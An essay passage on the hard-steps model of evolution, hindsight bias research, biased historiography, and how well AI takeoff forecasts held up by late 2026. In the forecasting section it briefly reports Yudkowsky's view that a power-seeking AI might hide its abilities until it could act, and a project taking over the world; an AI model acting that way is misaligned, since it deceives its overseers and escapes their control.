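Carter considered the possibility that intelligence evolves easily but had to wait for something, and found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the slow change of Earth's surface caused the delay. To live somewhere permanently, people need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The air probably did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history.

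Mills and colleagues also question whether the proposed hard steps were improbable. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. Biologists often infer that each was unlikely because it seems to have happened only once. But the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from taking the same step. Early life, for example, eventually added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

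Other lineages may also have succeeded and then died out without leaving a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with about 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this step had happened twice.

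This is the problem of the missing horses on a much larger scale. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. Their alternative requires the changes in Earth's surface to have been likely, and they acknowledge that this is unknown. If the rise of oxygen was itself a lucky event, their alternative still depends on something improbable, though in geology rather than biology.

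Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but still thinks there were hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, his revised formula fits two or three hard steps in total, including the origin of humans. He counts humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a species with advanced technology could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. The oxygen requirement shortens that period to about 400 million years, but it does not explain why no such species appeared in that time before humans.

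Neither account gives evolution a goal. Watson attributes the existence of observers to unlikely events, while Mills and colleagues describe a trend in oxygen that gradually removed a constraint. Telescopes that can analyze the air of distant planets may help decide between the two accounts. Watson expects oxygen produced by photosynthesis to be very rare, while Mills and colleagues expect it to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Because oxygen can also form without life, astronomers would look for a second gas such as methane, which does not last long in air that contains oxygen unless something keeps producing it.

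## How knowing the outcome changes the way people see the past

A row of horse skeletons misleads visitors because it leaves out most of the horses. People can also misjudge a complete account of the past just because they know how it turned out. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this by giving students identical accounts of an event and telling only some of them how it ended.

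### A war few people had heard of

For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff asked 100 students in Jerusalem to read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

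One group of 20 read only this passage. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that gave one of four outcomes as fact. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate with no outcome given | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
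| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each outcome seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, even though three of the four had not. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The estimates rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, but hardly anyone thought the outcome had been certain. The best-known example, the 18-point rise in the table, is one of the strongest.

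The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. In a second group that read about the Gurkhas, students rated each fact's relevance from 1 to 7. Those who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those given no outcome gave it 4.3. Students given no outcome rated the small size of the Gurkha force as the most relevant fact, at 6.0, while those who believed the British had won gave it 4.4.

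Some increase in the estimates is reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose a reader thinks the British chance of winning was either 20 or 80 percent and considers the two figures equally likely. Her estimate is then 50 percent. If she learns that the British won, 80 percent becomes four times as likely as 20 percent to be the right figure, and her estimate should rise to 68 percent.

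Fischhoff's second experiment therefore provides better evidence of an error. He told 80 students an outcome for each event but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were on average 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. For the Gurkha war, the average difference was only about one point. Fischhoff attributed this to chance, which is plausible with fewer than 21 people in each group.

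In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had been given an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. The same effect may make people in the past seem foolish for failing to foresee an outcome that only their critics know.

### Misremembered forecasts and obvious results

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes for each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space program. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

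Knowing the outcome made what happened seem more likely, but did much less to make the alternatives seem unlikely. Based on lines fitted to the median answers, students who had given an event a 40 percent chance remembered giving it about 69 percent if they believed it had happened and 32 percent if they believed it had not. For events they thought had happened, 67 percent of students showed the bias after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 percent did, little more than chance would produce.

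Scientific results can also seem obvious once people know them. Slovic and Fischhoff raised this problem in 1977 because critics sometimes dismiss findings as too predictable to need a study. They described experiments to participants, including one that tested whether a virgin rat would behave like a mother after an injection of a mother rat's blood. Some participants learned the first result, while others only imagined each possible one. Those who knew the result were more confident that repeating the experiment would produce it again.

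### How large is the bias?

Two reviews have combined the early research. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are similar.

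An effect of 0.39 means that if we pick one person who knows the outcome and one who does not, the first will give the higher estimate about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent with no bias. Both reviews found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as the length of a river. For real events, which are closer to what historians study, the effect was smaller than average.

Attempts to repeat the classic experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and one of Slovic and Fischhoff's with 608. FORRT's catalog of replications lists an effect of 0.60 for the Fischhoff replication, in the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and 0.40 for the other, in a separate entry. But in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues (2025)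 tested 431 Brazilians and found no clear difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Their combined estimate of the effect was only 0.12.

FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but this is probably the Brazilian study, because the titles and findings are so similar. One failure does not outweigh a larger success and two reviews of about a hundred studies each, but it suggests that the effect depends on who takes part or how researchers word the task.

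### Three effects with one name

Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, follows other psychologists in dividing hindsight bias into three effects. Suppose a driver crashes on an icy road. Afterwards, a friend may overestimate how likely she had thought a crash was, which is a distortion of memory. She may feel that the crash was bound to happen, which is a judgment about the world, or that she could have predicted it, which is a judgment about herself.

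These effects do not always occur together. In 2006 Hartmut Blank and Steffen Nestler reported that people saw the failure of Leipzig's bid for the Olympic Games as both inevitable and unforeseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had beforehand. The belief that history had a direction depends mainly on the sense of inevitability, while blaming people for not preventing a disaster depends more on the sense that they could have foreseen it.

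The sense of inevitability seems to come from looking for causes. Once people know an outcome, they search for earlier events that could have led to it and give those events more weight. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have gone wrong. Von der Beck reports that the bias does not appear when people cannot find a satisfying explanation.

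Fischhoff thought people absorbed the outcome into their knowledge at once and could not easily remove it. But Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who had already judged with hindsight lowered their estimates when asked to judge without it. These people could evidently set aside some of what they knew.

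The bias may also be a side effect of useful learning. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues found that people who learned the true values for some objects misremembered their earlier guesses but made better guesses about new objects.

### Wikipedia before and after an event

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so researchers can compare versions written before an event with those written after it. Von der Beck describes an earlier comparison that found hindsight bias in articles about disasters, but not in most other kinds of article. The later versions of the disaster articles made the event seem more likely and more foreseeable.

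Von der Beck also found that authors with a stronger bias wrote more biased articles, which could increase their readers' bias. In one of her studies, 446 people from six countries read an article about the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, in a version from either before or after the 2011 disaster. Those who read the later version saw the disaster as more likely and easier to foresee. An author can follow Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and reliable sources and still write a biased article, because they may select accurate sources that favor the outcome that occurred.

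In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) followed a state election. People who gave their views before and after the result showed hindsight bias, but readers who rated the Wikipedia article's versions from before and after found no sign of it. This was only one election, but it shows that written history can be less biased than its readers. Disasters may be harder to write about neutrally because people want an explanation for them.

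### Which remedies work?

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of those who did not know about the flood, 24 percent thought precautions had been necessary. Of those who knew, 57 percent found the city negligent, and a specific warning to avoid hindsight reduced this only to 56 percent. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff still concluded that warnings have no discernible effect.

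Thinking about how things could have turned out differently works better. Slovic and Fischhoff found that the bias shrank, but did not disappear, when readers explained how an experiment could have produced the opposite result. But trying to think of many alternatives can have the opposite effect. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Eulena Small asked readers of the Gurkha story to list either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently. Readers struggled to think of ten, and the difficulty made the real outcome seem more inevitable.

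General training has also had modest success. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 trials of training against various biases and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations.

Fischhoff also recommended reading documents written before the outcome, such as diaries and the messages that reached American commanders before Pearl Harbor. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, he describes how Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, tried not to learn what happened after the period he was writing about. Fischhoff admired the effort but pointed out that Freeman must still have known that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

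### The historian's version of the problem

Historians had noticed the problem long before psychologists measured it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticized historians who studied the past "with one eye, so to speak, upon the present". These historians divided people into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, and credited the winners with results they had never wanted. For example, they traced religious liberty to Martin Luther and other Protestant reformers. Butterfield argued that neither Protestants nor Catholics in the sixteenth century had been fighting for it, and that it grew out of their long conflict.

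R. H. Tawney, a historian of the English economy, wrote that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Fischhoff's students did much the same when they changed their ratings of the facts to suit the outcome.

Some hindsight is built into historical language. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto discussed sentences such as "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618". The sentence is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. Danto imagined a perfect witness who records everything, including people's thoughts, as it happens. Even this witness could not write that sentence, because it describes one event by what came later. "Newcomen built the first engine of the industrial revolution" is another example. It is misleading only if readers think it describes Newcomen's own aim, which was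 to drain a mine.

Danto's argument therefore supports the usual reply to Butterfield, that knowing the outcome is part of a historian's job. Historians can't write about everything, and later effects are a sensible reason to choose one event over another. In 1979 the philosopher David Hull defended historians of science who use present knowledge to explain the past. For example, historians can explain Germany's failed wartime tests of graphite only because they know the graphite contained boron.

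In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the stronger belief that history follows laws towards a fixed destination. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, he said, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper also distinguished trends from laws. A trend depends on conditions that can change, so one that has lasted for centuries may end within a decade.

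Popper's argument rules out a complete forecast, but people can sometimes foresee part of a discovery, as Szilard did with the chain reaction. The argument also does not show that every outcome was luck. Farming began independently in several regions, which is good evidence that it was likely once the ice age had ended.

### The bicycle that seemed to be a detour

The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, with a huge front wheel and a tiny back one, looks like a mistake to people who know the modern bicycle. Earlier bicycles had two wheels of similar size, and so did the "safety" bicycle that replaced the high-wheeler. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the high-wheeler to argue against histories that arrange inventions in a line leading to the version we use now.

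The large wheel on a high-wheel bicycle made it faster. The pedals turned the wheel directly, so each turn moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 14 feet for a wheel 54 inches across. Riders who wanted to go faster bought the largest wheel their legs could reach. A safety bicycle uses a chain instead. If its 30-inch back wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals, the rider travels almost 16 feet.

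The high-wheeler was a success with athletic young men, who liked its speed and the skill and some courage it took to ride. Thomas Stevens rode one around the world between 1884 and 1886. But it was a failure for many women and older men, because it was hard to ride in a long skirt and could throw its rider over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that whether a machine "works" depends on which group of users one asks, so a historian cannot explain why the safety bicycle replaced the high-wheeler just by saying that it worked better.

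The air-filled tire also meant different things to different people. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not much mind vibration, laughed at it until riders with air tires began to beat them. They then saw it as a way to go faster. With air tires, the low bicycle suited both racers and people who had been afraid of the high one.

Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, objected in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary sources and got some of the history wrong. Pinch and Bijker defended their general approach. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued in 1993 that studying the groups involved in a design can leave out people who had no say in it, and that this approach pays too little attention to a technology's consequences.

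Pinch and Bijker's account also risks understating the importance of the engineering. A strong, accurately made chain removed the main reason for a large wheel, whoever was riding. Once such chains existed, some kind of low, chain-driven bicycle was likely to succeed. But people who rode high-wheelers were buying the fastest bicycle they could get, not working towards a safer one, so the high-wheeler was not a detour.

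### How a straightened story can look fast

The bicycle also shows how a simplified history can make a change look faster than it was. In a short account, the safety bicycle may arrive with John Kemp Starley's Rover in 1885. Pinch and Bijker instead described a 19-year process that ran from 1879, when Harry Lawson patented a chain-driven bicycle that sold poorly, to 1898. If a historian leaves out Lawson's bicycle, its rivals and the dispute over tires, the story skips most of those years, and the remaining steps seem to lead straight to the result.

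Human brain size is a more extreme example. Most of the increases and decreases canceled out. Someone who imagined brains growing at the usual pace from the first skull to the last, without ever shrinking, would think the growth was more purposeful and over a thousand times faster than it was.

In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff wrote that people who see a change as inevitable tend to exaggerate its speed. They may be able to say when the great estates of ancient Rome were doomed without realizing that the estates took another two and a half centuries to disappear. He credited this idea to the historian David Hackett Fischer and cited no experiment. In the hindsight studies, researchers asked people about probability, relevance and blame, but not about how long a change had taken. The link between seeing history as directed and seeing it as fast is therefore still an inference.

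Psychologists could test this inference by giving two groups different accounts of the same change, both without dates. One account would include only the steps that led to the outcome, and the other would add failed designs and reversals. If the inference is right, the first group should guess that the change took less time. The accounts would need to be equally long, because a longer text might suggest a longer process.

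## Artificial intelligence as a test of the historical comparison

The debate about AI has produced many written forecasts, which can't be changed afterward to fit the outcome. Some of the best known relied on comparisons with farming, steam engines, electric motors or the evolution of the human brain. By December 2026, AI had advanced far enough to test several of them. The results depend on whether one looks at what AI can do or at how much it has changed the economy.

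### What each writer predicted

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson summarized the claim in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, writing that a cheap project in a basement could become able to take over the world in a weekend, before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky sometimes allowed for longer. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, in Yudkowsky's view, the process could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

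Hanson also expected growth to speed up greatly one day, but he thought the speed-up would be shared. By his count, dozens of factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but its rate had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore thought one more factor, such as an AI's ability to edit its own design, was unlikely to cause a fourth jump. He also thought each jump had spread its gains more evenly than the last. The European evidence fits this, since farmers largely replaced foragers, whereas other countries could copy British machines. Hanson called the three cases "useful if weak" evidence, which seems right for such a small sample.

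In 2018 Christiano stated the gradual view as a testable prediction. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and within eight years before it doubled within two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At the 2010s rate of 3.6 percent, doubling takes about twenty years. If Christiano is right, people will see several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes, and will have some time to prepare. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

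Yudkowsky did not accept that economic output would give any such warning. He argued that regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, and that a power-seeking AI might hide its abilities until it could act. In 2021 he wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, predicted much slower change, based on engines and motors. In October 2024 he guessed that it would take decades, because steam and electricity had needed better machines and redesigned factories before they transformed production. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that inventing a method can be quick, but organizations and laws adapt slowly, as they did to electricity. They later explained in *A guide to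 understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

A change that took decades would be gradual by Hanson's rule for what counts as sudden, since the world economy now doubles about one and a half times in thirty years. It would still be quick for the people living through it. One reader of Crawford's essay pointed out that, on his forecast, human work could lose almost all its economic value by the time a newborn finished graduate school.

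The choice of comparison largely determines the forecast. Alexander, for example, considered the seven million years between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans, which are 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian. The same share of the time since AI research began in 1955 is about one year, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander called the comparison forced, and nothing suggests that evolution and engineering should keep the same proportions. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with a different analogy.

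### Could AI do its own installing?

Forecasts of slow change depend on how long people need to reorganize their work around a new machine. The main objection is that AI might do the reorganizing. Unlike a steam engine, a sufficiently capable AI could study a business, write the software to connect itself to the company's records and train its own replacements. If people first used AI to improve AI, it would also become more skilled while businesses were still installing it.

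Several readers gave Crawford similar replies. One compared AI to an educated immigrant, who can join an economy within months because employers don't have to redesign anything. Another distinguished tools that assist workers from tools that replace them. Illustrators may take decades to learn everything a drawing program can do, but a client can stop hiring illustrators overnight. This reader had been getting quotes from artists for decorative initials on his website, and stopped the evening he found that an image generator was good enough.

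The reply is strong for work that people already do alone at a computer, since an AI can receive the same instructions and return the same files. It is weaker for work that requires new buildings, a license or winning people's trust. Simply replacing workers may also bring smaller gains than reorganizing the work. The first electric motors in factories simply replaced engines, and they saved little until owners redesigned the factories. But labor costs far more than engines did, so replacing workers could still have large effects without any redesign.

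All of this assumes an AI that can do a whole job. If a person must check every step, the AI is still an assistant, and Crawford's comparison applies.

### How fast ability has grown

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. In the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, not the time the model spends working, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

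In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, compared with METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months.

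METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. Since then the doubling time has roughly halved, so a single exponential no longer describes the whole record. This is a change in growth rate like those Hanson described for farming and industry, though a far smaller one. So far, a switch to a faster exponential would look much like the early part of a hyperbola. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. It had not ended by November 2026.

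The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), using 228 tasks and 26 models, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth since March 2025 more impressive, because all of it came after the easier stretch.

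The gains are uneven, however. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a speed-up in three of the measures it examined, and these mainly concern programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes reinforcement learning easier. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

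### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients paid for. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the July gain came from a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and returned it for correction. The top model also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. In November 2026, the model announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) raised the best score to 41.3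 percent.

That last rise would not count as a jump in AI Impacts' survey, which ignored anything less than ten years ahead of the trend. Up to July, the record had risen by about 1.5 percentage points a month. At that rate the next 25 points would have taken about 17 months, but they took four, so the new score was roughly a year ahead of the trend. No rise on this index could have qualified, because at 1.5 points a month the whole scale from zero to 100 percent covers less than six years of progress. The survey's method suits ships and bridges better than an index that may reach its maximum within a few years.

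AI models have been less impressive in tests inside real organizations. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the institute's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and graded them as they would grade staff. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

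Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's horizon at an 80 percent success rate with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He extrapolated from test scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied.

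The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size means little. Real research includes vague or impossible tasks at which people would often fail too, an objection Naam himself discusses. The figure of 26.7 hours is also his estimate, not a METR measurement. The Remote Labor Index gives reason to doubt that AI improves only on artificial tests, because its projects came from real clients and scores rose quickly. AI appears to be much less capable at messy work than at tidy work, and its progress on messy work appears to have been fast in some places and slow in others.

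### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Yudkowsky's prediction depends on a cycle in which AI improves AI. Nobody could measure such a cycle in 2008, but by late 2026 there was some evidence of one. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined research at Anthropic and found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

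A feedback loop that would die out without human researchers could still double the pace of research, so a doubled pace does not show that the cycle can sustain itself. The researchers are like a steady outside supply of neutrons to a nuclear pile. If the pile has a multiplication factor of 0.5 and receives one neutron per round, the number of neutrons levels off at two per round.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the cycle into stages. Better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose a 10 percent gain in ability lets AI do 20 percent more research work. Because experiments also need scarce computer chips, total effort rises by only 10 percent, which eventually improves ability by 9 percent. Each round's gain is then smaller than the last. If the extra work raised total effort by 12 percent instead,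 ability would improve by 10.8 percent, and progress would keep speeding up.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that AI would automate its own research sooner than he had thought. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it down. METR saw no such bottleneck yet. Its findings rule out the view that extra research labor is useless without extra chips, but they provide much less evidence about what happens after another few doublings.

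### Effects on output, productivity and jobs

AI had not noticeably changed the total output of any large economy by the autumn of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported no large effects on output or employment so far. At the end of 2025, people were using AI to help with 5.7 percent of work tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a "productivity paradox", in which AI masters one test after another while its economic effect seems to grow more slowly.

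One reason is that AI, like early steam power, is still too small a part of the economy to affect the national figures much. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, which is a lot for two young companies but less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would pass 2 percent of present world output after three years and 7 percent after four. Revenue is only a rough guide to economic effect, since customers may gain much more than they pay, or less. Still, small effects today don't rule out large ones soon.

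Freelance work is a good place to look for early signs of AI replacing workers, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 49,610 freelancers on the website Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Education, experience and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

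The fall would probably have been much larger than 7 percent if AI could replace most of these freelancers. However, Siddiq and Zhang's data end before the Remote Labor Index rose sharply, so they mainly show the effects of AI that could rarely finish a project alone.

### Forecasts made in advance

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by researchers, the public, company leaders and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). He found that almost everyone had underestimated the progress. The table gives some of his examples. FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming.

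| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
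| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey, was almost three decades too late. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize offered by a foundation, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd himself had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

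Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with results on several tests. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were also close on most of the other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd's forecast for company revenue may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or jobs by now.

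The errors therefore concern ability far more than economic effects. Todd says this is partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. An observer of British industry in 1780 had the same difficulty. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes an extremely fast takeoff, was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd cites its publisher's estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

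### Which predictions have held up

Yudkowsky's picture of a small, unnoticed project has proved least accurate so far. Large companies built the leading systems, at great expense, while outsiders tested each new model. AI has also contributed a good deal to AI research without any leap in capability over a weekend. But his claim about speed concerned an AI that could redesign itself without human help. Nobody has yet reported one, so that claim remains untested.

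Hanson's expectation that no single project would pull far ahead has held up. When Anthropic's best model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent, a level the record had first passed less than four months earlier. These scores don't show whether the gains will be widely shared outside a few companies. Hanson was wrong about where AI would come from, since he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains. The economy has shown no sign of the next growth period he described.

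Progress in AI ability has been closer to what Christiano expected. Weaker systems came before stronger ones, and the main measures passed through intermediate values, though quickly. His prediction about output is untested, because output has not yet doubled within eight years, let alone four.

Crawford wrote in 2024 that AI had little memory and "scant ability to plan". He expected these weaknesses to disappear with time, and his description is already out of date, since models can now complete 27-hour tasks. He also predicted only modest economic gains in the next few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption. Both predictions have been right so far, but two years is too short to test a forecast of decades.

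Economic data cannot yet show which of these views is right, because they all allow for an early period with little effect on growth. Crawford, Narayanan and Kapoor expect one because adoption takes time, Christiano because the acceleration he predicts has only begun, and Yudkowsky because he never expected a warning in the output data. World growth of 9 percent a year, enough to double output in eight years, would be strong evidence for Christiano's view over both slower and more sudden forecasts.

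### How the field tells its own past

The short version of the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, already makes their development look direct. Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron in 1958. In 1986 researchers popularized a way to train networks with several layers, in 2012 such a network won an important image-recognition contest, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The list is accurate, but like the row of horse skeletons, it leaves out the other branches, including the approach that most AI researchers preferred for decades, which was to program computers with explicit symbols and rules.

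The usual account of the gap after 1958 is also too simple. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a machine cannot do certain simple tasks, such as outputting yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, each input alone must produce a yes, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. With neither input on, the total is zero and the output must be no, so *t* is at least zero. Then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the machine wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

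A network with a second layer can do this task easily by combining one unit that detects "at least one" with another that detects "both". In 1969 nobody had a good general method for training such networks, and Minsky and Papert guessed, without proving it, that extending the perceptron in this way would lead nowhere.

In a 1996 study of this controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that people came to treat the book as proof that neural networks had failed because the symbolic approach was by then winning the field's funding and authority. Researchers could interpret the same proofs in different ways, and interest in neural networks had begun to fall before the book appeared. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, their supporters recast the book as an obstacle that had held up a promising idea.

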